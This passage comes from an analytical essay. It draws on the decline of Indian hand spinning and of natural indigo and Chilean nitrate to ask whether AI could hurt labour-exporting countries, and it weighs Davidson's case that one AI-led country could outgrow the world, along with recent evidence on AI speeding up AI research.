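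Broadberry and Gupta's wage figures count against the early part of this account. Between 1770 and 1790, Indian cotton workers' earnings rose by about a third, from 1.5 to 2 shillings a week. Lancashire cotton workers' earnings rose by almost half, so Indian labour became cheaper relative to British labour. However, the Indian figures come from different regions and sources, and may hide a sharper rise in Bengal. Expensive food may well have hurt Indian producers, but it doesn't explain how British mills undercut them while paying rising wages.

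The British government also protected its textile producers from Indian competition. Parliament banned printed Indian cottons in 1701 and extended the ban to most plain cottons in 1721, except for goods that merchants would re-export. It repealed these laws in 1774. The historian Patrick O'Brien and colleagues think the bans gave the British cotton industry an important boost. Broadberry and Gupta think they made little difference, partly because smugglers evaded them and partly because they couldn't help British firms sell abroad. The extent of the smuggling is unknown. Imports grew, but official records show that re-exports roughly equalled imports, as the law required, so this growth is weak evidence that Indian cloth was reaching British customers.

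In India, the colonial government left the market open to British mills. It abolished the duty on imported cotton goods in 1882. When it needed the revenue again in the 1890s, it brought the duty back, but after complaints from Lancashire it also taxed cloth from Indian mills.

An independent India could have set a higher tariff on British cloth, but a modest increase wouldn't have saved hand production of fine cloth. Broadberry and Gupta estimate that British export prices in 1820 were 43% of Indian ones. Closing that gap would have taken a tariff of about 130%, ignoring shipping costs. A lower tariff might have been enough to protect coarse cloth.

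Tariffs could have helped Indians set up their own mechanised mills. In the United States, high tariffs helped mills get started and win a large share of the home market, although they never competed successfully abroad for long. With similar tariffs, India's hand spinners would probably still have lost their work, but to mills in Bombay rather than Lancashire. More of the new wages and profits would have stayed in India. Machines therefore explain most of the decline of hand spinning, and British rule helps explain why so much of the work left the country.

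China's experience suggests that colonial rule wasn't necessary for a large decline. Britain never governed most of China, yet China's share of world manufacturing fell by more than four-fifths between 1800 and 1900. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain used steam gunboats in a war against China, and treaties after the war limited the tariffs China could charge. China also went through a devastating civil war in the 1850s and 1860s.

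Britain controlled Bengal before it had the machines, which complicates the argument that automation leads to leverage. Political control more clearly helped British industry, by keeping a large market open to it. The industry's profits added to the wealth that Britons later invested abroad.

### Whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence

Historians use the term Great Divergence for the income gap that opened between industrialising countries and the rest of the world. Kenneth Pomeranz popularised the term in a 2000 book. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) whether AI could cause a second divergence. The Council advises the American president, and its paper promotes his policy of American dominance in AI. In April the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's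 annual economic report, opened with the same comparison.

The Council leaves the question open. Predictions in the studies it cites range from a rise in output of about 1% to one of more than 45%, mostly within a decade or so. It puts the gain from the earlier information technology revolution at about 14% of American output. An effect near the bottom of the range would be far too small to cause a divergence like that of the nineteenth century, when Britain's industrial output per person rose more than sixfold. AI that can do all human tasks would be the most likely to cause a divergence, but the Council mostly leaves it out of its analysis, though it cites work by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth reaches 45% a year.

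The earliest British cotton machines had too small an advantage to overcome India's lower wages, but those wages no longer protected Indian spinners once the machines had improved enough. If AI becomes cheap enough, firms may stop buying work from low-wage countries in the same way. The high price of AI agents today is weak evidence against this.

The Council suggests that AI could increase employment if lower prices raise demand enough, an effect known as Jevons' paradox. Demand for cotton goods did grow as they became cheaper, and British mills went from using 4.8 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the 1770s to 526 million in the 1840s. But the new factory jobs were in Britain, while the spinners who lost work included millions of women in India. AI could likewise raise employment worldwide while reducing it in particular countries.

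The comparison with AI is weaker on access to the technology. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, and India's first successful cotton mills opened in the 1850s, about seventy years after Crompton invented the mule. In AI, seven countries had a model among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and the Council cites a Microsoft estimate that the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. Countries without such models can still use them, and an Indian company can rent the same model as its American competitors, which Indian spinners could not do with British mules. The United States accounted for 19% of ChatGPT's web traffic, and middle-income countries for half of all generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of use, partly because many people there lack electricity, so they may have more in common with nineteenth-century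 India.

Shipping costs helped Indian producers keep most of their home market for decades after they had lost Britain's. Distance gives office workers much less protection from AI, because a company can deliver software to another country almost instantly. AI could therefore displace office work much faster than British mills displaced spinning. Work that someone has to do in person remains harder to replace from abroad.

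Unlike colonial India, most countries today can also tax or block foreign services and support their own producers. That may keep some work and income at home. But if protected local AI is worse or more expensive, every firm that uses it will find it harder to compete abroad, as America's protected cotton mills did.

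## What countries that sell labour could lose

Many countries depend on selling labour to foreign customers. Their governments can tax or block foreign AI at home, but they can't make customers abroad keep buying. Bangladesh exports clothes made by its factory workers, and India sells programmers' work over the internet. The Philippines sends nurses, sailors and housekeepers overseas, and they send part of their pay home. If machines did this work more cheaply, such countries would lose income. They could also lose leverage, because a country whose workers are hard to replace can threaten to withhold them.

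### Workers as a bargaining counter

In February 2018, police in Kuwait found the body of a Filipino housekeeper, Joanna Demafelis, in a freezer. The Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, banned new workers from going to Kuwait, where about 250,000 Filipinos lived, most of them domestic workers. In April Kuwait expelled the Philippine ambassador after embassy staff helped housekeepers flee their employers. But in May it signed an agreement with the Philippines that barred employers from holding workers' passports, let workers keep their phones and guaranteed them a weekly day off. The Philippines then lifted the ban.

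The threat worked partly because the Philippines asked for little. Kuwaiti families could have hired from India or Sri Lanka instead, but that would have taken time and trouble, and granting a day off was easier. In 2023, after another killing, the Philippines stopped sending first-time domestic workers, and Kuwait responded by suspending new visas for all Filipinos for about a year.

Host countries can also use migrants to pressure the countries they come from. In 1990, after Yemen refused to back the coalition against Iraq, Saudi Arabia withdrew the privileges that let Yemenis work there freely. About 800,000 went home, and Yemen lost the money they had been sending.

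Machines would weaken the sending country both when it threatens to withdraw its workers and when the host country threatens to expel them. If the host would lose 8 units without the workers, and robots cut that loss to 2, the sender's leverage falls from 8 to 2. This can happen before any worker loses a job, since the host may keep hiring people as long as they cost less than robots. The host can also expel workers with less harm to itself, which makes its threats to do so more believable.

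A country can also lose income without losing leverage, if it had none. A clothing company that dislikes Bangladesh's terms can order from Vietnam, so Bangladesh would gain little by threatening to stop production. Most labour exporters are probably in this position. Losing the income would still weaken them indirectly, because a government short of foreign currency finds it harder to turn down a loan with conditions attached.

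For now, Filipino housekeepers have less to fear from AI than Filipino call-centre agents do, because robots are still bad at housework.

### How a richer world could make labour exporters poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, set out how automation could raise world output and still leave whole countries worse off. In their model, a developing country has workers but no capital. It exports simple goods that take a lot of labour, such as textiles, and rich countries combine these with capital to make everything people consume. World output per worker is *k*^α, where *k* is capital per worker and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The wage is what remains for each worker:

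*w* = (1 − α) × *k*^α

The wage is also the developing country's terms of trade, the amount of imports it gets for each unit of its exports. Automation raises α. As in the model of Benzell and colleagues, firms adopt the new technology only where capital is plentiful enough (here, *k* > 1).

A higher α raises output, which makes each worker's contribution more valuable and pushes the wage up, but it also cuts workers' share of output, which pushes the wage down. The table shows what happens when α goes from 0.4 to 0.5, at two levels of capital per worker.

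| | *k* = 2 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| World output | +7% | +23% |
| Income of the labour-exporting country | −11% | +3% |
| Income of capital owners | +34% | +54% |

When capital is only moderately abundant, the new technology raises output too little to make up for labour's smaller share. If α rises slightly from 0.4, the wage falls whenever *k* is below about 5.3.

Nearly all countries own some capital. In the *k* = 2 case, a country with a little under half the world's average capital per worker breaks even, because its gains on capital offset its losses on labour. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to be among the winners.

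When AI replaces labour that a developing country sells abroad, the winners live in other countries, so the developing country's government can't tax them to compensate the losers, as it could if they lived at home. It would have to ask foreign governments for help, and they could attach conditions.

The loss may not last. Higher returns encourage people to save and invest, so *k* rises and wages recover. Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers must end up better off if capital and labour are the only inputs and savers don't start demanding a higher return. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, its owners may take the gains and leave workers permanently poorer. AI that helps workers rather than replacing them could raise wages from the start. The model therefore supports expecting losses in some conditions, but it can't be used to predict how many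 years a recovery would take.

Poor countries were finding it harder to attract factory work well before the current AI boom. Manufacturing's share of jobs usually rises as a country industrialises and then declines as people move into services. In 2016 the economist Dani Rodrik pointed out that the decline was starting much earlier than it used to, which he called premature deindustrialisation. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, the share peaked when income per head was around $14,000, in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries, it seemed to have peaked at about $700.

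Rodrik thought labour-saving technology explained most of the decline in manufacturing jobs in rich countries, while trade mattered more in poor ones. As manufactured goods became cheaper on world markets, factories in countries that had opened to trade couldn't compete. Asian countries with strong manufacturing exports largely avoided these losses. A country can therefore lose manufacturing jobs because of machines used abroad, as India's hand spinners lost work to British mills.

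The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that robots could leave poor countries unable to sell their labour either at home or abroad. Nearly every country that has grown rich since Britain did began with textiles and clothing, because the machines are simple and even a badly paid sewing job is better than subsistence farming. Nobody buys socks because of who made them, so if robots could make them more cheaply, they would take the whole market. Rich countries would also lose their main self-interested reason for admitting migrants.

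That scenario depends on robots that can handle soft cloth for less than a Bangladeshi worker's wage, and there is little sign of them yet. Even in China, clothing and textile firms buy few robots.

### What synthetic indigo and nitrate did to their suppliers

Korinek and Stiglitz apply similar equations to countries that export natural resources. In the past, some of these countries' exports collapsed after a cheap substitute arrived.

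Indigo, a blue dye, came mainly from plants grown in India. Between 1880 and 1896, world output was worth an average of 80 million marks a year, as much as the sales of all Europe's coal-tar dye factories (Kumar 2007, *Plantation science*). The German chemist Adolf Baeyer made indigo in a laboratory in 1878. Two years later, the chemical company BASF began selling printers a product based on his work, but it cost twice as much as the natural dye and few of them wanted it. BASF needed a cheaper raw material, and in 1890 a chemist in Zurich found a way to make indigo from naphthalene, a coal-tar product. BASF spent until July 1897 developing synthetic indigo for sale, and a second German firm, Hoechst, launched its own soon after.

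Within a decade, indigo exports from Calcutta fell to less than a fifth of their 1895–96 level. World production of plant indigo fell from 19,000 tonnes in 1897 to 1,000 tonnes in 1914, according to a commonly cited estimate.

Indigo producers in India cut their prices drastically, without success, as Macmillan's *Global Trade* recounts. They could hardly cut wages, because the peasants were already close to revolt. They asked for tariff protection in Britain, which refused on free-trade grounds. They set up five research stations, and by 1903 had found a plant from Java that yielded 50% more dye than the local one. But the German companies kept cutting their costs too, and their dye was purer and more consistent. During the First World War Germany couldn't supply its foreign customers, which gave the planters some hope, but by the end of the war nearly all industrial users had switched.

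Indigo is an awkward precedent for the loss of leverage, because India wasn't independent and Europeans owned most of the industry. Kumar, in *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo*, describes how planters used contract law and coercion to make peasants grow the crop for very low pay. The planters and their bankers, who had invested some £4.5 million by one planter's estimate, were the clearest losers. Some peasants may have been glad to stop growing it. The bargaining power from supplying the world's dye passed to Germany, whose companies made over 90% of synthetic dyes.

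Chile is a closer comparison because it was an independent state. It mined nitrate, which farmers used as fertiliser and armies used in explosives. Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the world's nitrogen in the 1890s and still over half in 1913, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. For decades, the government got about half of its revenue from taxing nitrate exports.

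German chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and a factory was doing so on a large scale by 1913. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate during the First World War, Germany expanded the industry to make explosives. Time's *Business & Finance*, written as Chile marked a hundred years of nitrate exports, traces the growing synthetic competition to that wartime need. Chile responded by merging its nitrate producers into a trust, but exports still fell from nearly 3 million tonnes in 1929 to under 300,000 in 1932, partly because farmers everywhere bought less fertiliser during the Depression.

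Chile's nitrate industry went bankrupt but had recovered by the start of the Second World War, according to *Fertilizer for Victory*, a paper on Chile's nitrate trade with the United States. Chile had once supplied most of the world, but the war closed many of its markets and left the United States as its main customer. Chile's sales company had to agree prices and quantities each year with the American government, and the United States had other sources of nitrogen.

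Synthetic indigo and synthetic nitrate, like the first cotton machines, did little harm to exporters at first. Synthetic indigo existed for nearly twenty years before it hurt India's exports, and then most of the trade disappeared in ten. AI's limited effect on labour exporters so far may be just as temporary. But countries that export labour will probably lose their markets more gradually, because labour consists of thousands of different tasks, while indigo and nitrate were each a single uniform product that a chemist could copy exactly. A clerk can also retrain more easily than a nitrate mine can switch to another mineral.

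### Indian and Philippine services

India's and the Philippines' sales of services abroad had not collapsed more than two years after ChatGPT came out. India's services exports grew by 13.6% to $387.5 billion in the year to March 2025, according to its commerce ministry. In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourcing companies employed 1.82 million people and earned $38 billion in 2024, and their trade association expected 1.9 million jobs and $40 billion in 2025.

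In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Entry-level workers in India have suffered disproportionately. The Bank also compared about 196,000 South Asian firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Firms more exposed to AI slowed their hiring, and the slowdown was sharper at local branches of foreign multinationals and at firms with foreign customers than at purely local firms.

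This pattern would appear if foreign buyers were replacing Indian labour with AI, since a multinational can easily move a task from Bangalore to a data centre. But it could also appear because firms with foreign customers adopt AI faster themselves, or because many of those customers cut their technology budgets after the pandemic boom. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced about 12,000 job cuts in 2025, which its chief executive blamed on a skills mismatch rather than AI. Studies disagree on whether AI reduces the work that rich countries send abroad. Some find more offshoring, some find no effect, and some find less offshoring on online freelancing platforms.

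Exports can rise while recruitment falls if AI lets each worker do more. The World Bank cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support agents by 15%. A client with the same number of calls would then need 13% fewer agents. India or the Philippines could keep most of the revenue while young graduates lost job opportunities. Employment would fall before national income and any leverage that comes with it.

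How long clients keep using human agents depends on price. The Philippine outsourcing industry earns about $21,000 a year for each person it employs, so clients would be tempted to drop human agents altogether if an AI agent could handle the same calls for much less.

Remittances from migrants show no sign of falling. India received about $135 billion in the year to March 2025, a record. Filipinos abroad sent home $34.5 billion in cash in 2024, and that amount was still growing by about 3% a year through most of 2025. Many of these workers clean, build, nurse or crew ships, which AI can't yet do.

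### Why fewer jobs are at risk in poor countries

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones, which seems to contradict the idea that poor countries have most to lose. Most people in poorer countries don't work in offices. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost nine in ten work in businesses with fewer than ten people, mostly in farming, shops and hospitality, and more than half work for themselves.

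Evidence on hiring fits these estimates. In data from 84 economies, job postings in occupations that AI can easily replace fell in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. The drop in other countries was much smaller and could not be distinguished from chance.

These percentages describe a country's whole workforce, but the jobs that bring in foreign money are a small and unusual part of it. Outsourcing employs under 4% of Filipino workers but earns the equivalent of about 8% of national income. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as regional exporters of services, and youth unemployment exceeds 25% in some countries in their region. Losing a few per cent of jobs could do these economies a lot of harm if the losses were concentrated in these sectors.

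Poorer countries also have far more workers, roughly 3 billion compared with about 600 million in high-income countries. So 4.5% of jobs in poorer countries is some 135 million, while 14.2% in high-income countries is about 85 million.

The 4.5% also covers only generative AI, which mainly does office work. The World Bank modelled what share of workers in low- and middle-income countries AI could replace or help by 2035. The share is 25% if AI makes moderate progress. It exceeds 50% if AI also spreads to routine manual work, and many of the additional jobs are in factories and on farms. Robots are therefore a bigger threat than generative AI to countries that export clothes or send builders abroad.

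### What cheap expertise could give back

Poor countries are short of doctors, engineers, teachers and agricultural advisers, and AI may supply some of that expertise cheaply. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let these countries achieve in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred. A country that became more productive at home would depend less on selling labour abroad and could more easily refuse a foreign demand.

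Some of the evidence is encouraging. In Ghana, pupils who used an AI mathematics tutor by text message for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year's worth of extra learning in eight months, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. A phone app called Nuru diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did, and works without an internet connection. Better translation could also help small firms sell services in languages their staff don't speak.

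Advice is less useful to people who can't judge it. In Kenya, small business owners got an AI mentor through WhatsApp. Owners whose businesses were already doing well asked for specific advice and did better. Those who were struggling tended to follow generic suggestions that didn't suit them, and their results got worse.

Access to AI is also uneven. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. A study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organisation and the World Bank, covered in Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026), suggests that losses could come before gains. The clerks and call-centre agents whom AI might replace are usually online already, but Dawn reports that many of the people it might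 help don't have a reliable internet connection.

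## Whether an early lead in automation can compound

Countries that lose work to foreign machines could later buy their own and catch up, but that would be harder if the first country to automate kept growing faster than the rest. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that such a country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative, and it depends on growth working differently than it does now.

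### When a larger economy grows faster

In recent history, national economies have doubled about every 30 years. If two of them grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. America's output is about eight times Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

Davidson expects growth to speed up once machines can do both the mental and physical work people do. A country today can turn its output into more factories but not into more people, so each new factory has fewer workers to run it. If it could also turn output into machine workers, more output would bring more labour, which would bring more output.

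Machine workers alone would make growth faster than it is today, but the growth rate would then hold steady. In the production function used earlier, a country that doubles its ordinary capital and its combined workforce doubles its output, and can then double everything again in the same time. For growth to keep accelerating, productivity has to rise as well, so that each generation of machines builds the next one sooner. Davidson therefore also relies on feedback that economies already have, such as larger economies doing more research.

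He illustrates the result with this equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* sets how much the growth rate rises with output. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, where *Y* is current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table shows two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with *k* = 0.01.

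| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 4% | 1.3% | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 10% | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0% | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it must fail before then. By that year the follower has only reached 2, where the leader began. The follower is always 50 years behind, but 50 years of growth multiplies output by more as growth speeds up. In a less extreme example from Davidson, a country whose economy is 50% larger than a rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both countries follow the same path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the rival's.

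The result depends heavily on how much size speeds up growth, which nobody has measured for an automated economy. In Davidson's equation, doubling output doubles the growth rate. If doubling output instead raised the growth rate by only 7%, say from 3% to 3.2%, the leader's share would rise from 67% to 70% by the time its economy had grown tenfold. With Davidson's equation, it would reach 92%. Growth accelerates in both cases, but with the weaker effect the lead compounds so slowly that other events could easily reverse it. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

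### Why the leader would need more than half the world economy

A small country in a large trading bloc can share in the whole bloc's growth. If the United States had 25% of world output and stopped trading with everyone else, the other 75% could act as one economy and, by Davidson's equation, grow three times as fast as the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

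Above that threshold, a leader could stop trading and still pull ahead, leaving the other countries further behind every year. This would give it considerable leverage even while it kept trading. Davidson thinks the leader could use that leverage to insist on trade deals that preserved its advantage.

No country is self-sufficient, though. The United States can't make advanced chips without foreign suppliers such as ASML, and replacing them would take years. Davidson answers that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also reduce its ties gradually and accept temporarily slower growth, which might be a small sacrifice if its economy were doubling every year.

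This answer assumes that both sides suffer equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest with 40. If the break cuts the leader's output by two thirds and the others' by one third, the leader is left with 20 and the others with about 27. A country that depends on a few foreign chokepoints could therefore lose its majority of output if it tried to use that majority as leverage.

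Members of a bloc might also hesitate to outgrow their rivals for fear that the bloc would later split in the same way. If 100 equal partners shared the world economy, 51 of them could band together and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Knowing this, they might all prefer that nobody started. Davidson's best replies are that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could stop any group from breaking away.

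The second reply doesn't help an alliance. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have about 50.5% of world output. If Australia left, the others would have 49%. Adding allies such as South Korea would give the bloc a larger margin, but each member would still have some bargaining power because it could threaten to leave.

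Davidson is more convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology than by these objections. He thinks a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. Copying is an especially serious threat because growth accelerates only if productivity keeps rising, and the better methods that raise productivity are easier to copy than factories.

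### Britain's rise as a guide to America's

Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States above half of world output because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that a similar rise would take America's share from 25% to about 70%. Multiplying 25% by eight would give an impossible 200%, so he reasonably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's instead. That ratio would rise from 1 to 3 now to 8 to 3, giving America 8/11 of world output, or about 73%.

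The eightfold figure is harder to defend. Davidson measures it from 1500 to 1900, and much of that time was before the Industrial Revolution. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, gives these estimates for the United Kingdom:

| | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 8.2% |

Britain's share had already more than doubled by 1700, long before Crompton's mule, and it roughly tripled from 1700 to 1870. Applying the same method to that later period takes the United States from 25% to about 53%, barely over the threshold. Using only the rise from 1820 to 1870 leaves the US share below 40%. Maddison also warns that estimates for the years before 1820 involve more conjecture, so the starting point is the least reliable part of the eightfold rise.

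The result also depends on America's starting share of world output, which is about 25% at market exchange rates but nearer 15% in estimates that adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. From 15%, an eightfold rise in the ratio of America's output to the rest of the world's would bring its share to only about 59%, and a rise as large as the one from 1700 to 1870 would bring it to 37%.

Some of Britain's gain also came from population growth. Between 1700 and 1870 its share of world population rose from 1.4% to 2.5%, so its output per head less than doubled relative to the world average. According to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development*, British output per head grew by only 0.48% a year in this period. He attributes Britain's lead to how rarely its economy shrank, rather than to fast growth. The lead lasted for decades but didn't compound, and by the early twentieth century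 the United States had overtaken Britain.

The United States is a better precedent for a country that can add workers quickly. In Maddison's data, its population grew from 10 million in 1820 to 98 million in 1913, and its share of world output rose from 1.8% to 18.9%. Its share was higher in 1950 but has fallen since. Maddison's tables cover two thousand years, and no country had more than a third of world output in any of the years they list. A country with more than half would be unprecedented, but this record is a limited guide because no past country could manufacture workers.

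### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI does make growth accelerate, the acceleration will probably begin in AI research, because better software can spread across existing chips in days, while a factory takes years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast, through more chips, more efficient training and better ways of using trained models. Once AI does about as much research as people, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it does now.

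For a lead to compound in this way, AI has to speed up AI research repeatedly, with each improvement making the next one come sooner. A single speed-up could still widen the gap. If progress becomes twice as fast, a rival that stays six months behind ends up twice as far behind in ability, but the gap then stops widening.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's 11-week study at Anthropic between August and October 2026, which examined internal test results, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and included interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes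 probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR reached its 80% figure.

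Anthropic's speedup may instead have come from a new training method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on a broad index of AI ability also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, which work through a problem at length before answering, and coding agents were still too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's similar speedup came in late 2025, so the company may have been getting the same benefit later. If so, each company has had one doubling from the new method, and neither doubling shows AI accelerating its own development.

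The change is sharper in OpenAI's own data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis of these figures written for METR. The 13 models in the record were all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Under the usual relationship between loss and the resources used in training, the decline would have slowed.

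The faster rate is based on less than a year of data, and the improvement could come from a backlog of advances applied at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power together. Loss would then fall steeply for a while before slowing to something closer to the old pace.

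A fall in loss doesn't translate directly into useful ability either. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't account for the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of ability show no matching break. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work.

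In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. But in November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

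Both statements could be true. The newspaper describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and this can happen without progress accelerating. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster.

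OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents are improving quickly, but they still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts put the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at 33 times the length found in OpenAI's records and 41 times the length found in Google's.

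AI is probably making some AI research faster, but the evidence for repeated acceleration is weak. It would be stronger if the pace at several companies doubled again with no new training method or backlog to explain it. Such evidence could come soon. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

### Slow tasks, energy and construction

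Faster AI research could still have a modest effect on a whole economy. In 1967 the economist William Baumol showed that when productivity rises quickly in some activities and slowly in others, the slow ones take up a growing share of costs. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and concluded that essential tasks that are hard to improve could hold back growth even if machines became extremely good at everything else.

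Suppose half of an economy's costs initially go on tasks that machines make 30% more productive every year, and half on tasks that improve by 2% a year. If the economy needs both kinds in fixed proportions, overall productivity rises by 14% in the first year, 4.3% in the tenth and 2.2% in the twentieth. By then the fast-improving tasks account for less than 1% of costs, so improving them further has little effect on overall productivity. Growth slows, whereas in Davidson's equation it speeds up.

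Davidson's argument avoids this problem by assuming that machines can do both physical and mental work, which leaves no slow tasks for people to do. Economists who expect modest growth mostly doubt that machines will be able to do both soon. There is some support for this doubt, since current robots can't reliably load a dishwasher. Growth also slows less than in the example if people can easily replace slow tasks with fast ones.

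Some steps would stay slow even if they were fully automated. Concrete has to set, a drug trial has to follow patients for months, and a new power station needs a site and a grid connection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself predicts less dramatic progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. AI's expansion also currently relies on human builders, as the extra construction jobs around data centres show.

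How fast machines can build more machines matters as much as how capable they are. Davidson considers an extreme case in which one company has nine months before its rivals match its AI. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would end with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But he first estimated that, soon after AI could do all human work, physical capital would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the company's AI would probably be more advanced than that when the nine months began, which makes faster doubling more plausible, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.

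Energy sets a more distant limit. Earth receives about 9,000 times as much power from sunlight as people now use. If energy use doubled every year, it would exceed the power of that sunlight in a little over 13 years. Greater efficiency would allow output to grow for longer, but not indefinitely. Davidson accepts that a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that other countries would then catch up.

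Davidson suggests that a leader might prevent this by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could have an advantage no rival on Earth could match. He doesn't know whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. If countries instead claimed resources in proportion to their output, a leader with 90% of the world economy could make its dominance permanent, but one with 25% would get only a quarter of the resources.

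## How leads have been copied, and attempts to stop the copying

Davidson's leader can outgrow the world only if other countries fail to copy its technology. Copying can make countries grow faster than the one they copy, and it has helped many catch up. Britain tried to prevent copying during the Industrial Revolution by keeping its skilled workers and textile machines in the country. The United States is now trying to prevent it by restricting exports of AI chips.

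### Why followers can grow faster than leaders

A country behind the technological frontier can adopt methods that others have already tested, which usually costs less and takes less time than inventing better ones, as countries at the frontier have to do. From 1950 to 1973 Japan's output per head grew by about 8% a year, more than three times as fast as America's, partly because Japanese firms licensed foreign technology and improved on it.

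In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps described this kind of growth with an equation:

*g* = *c* × (*T*/*A* − 1)

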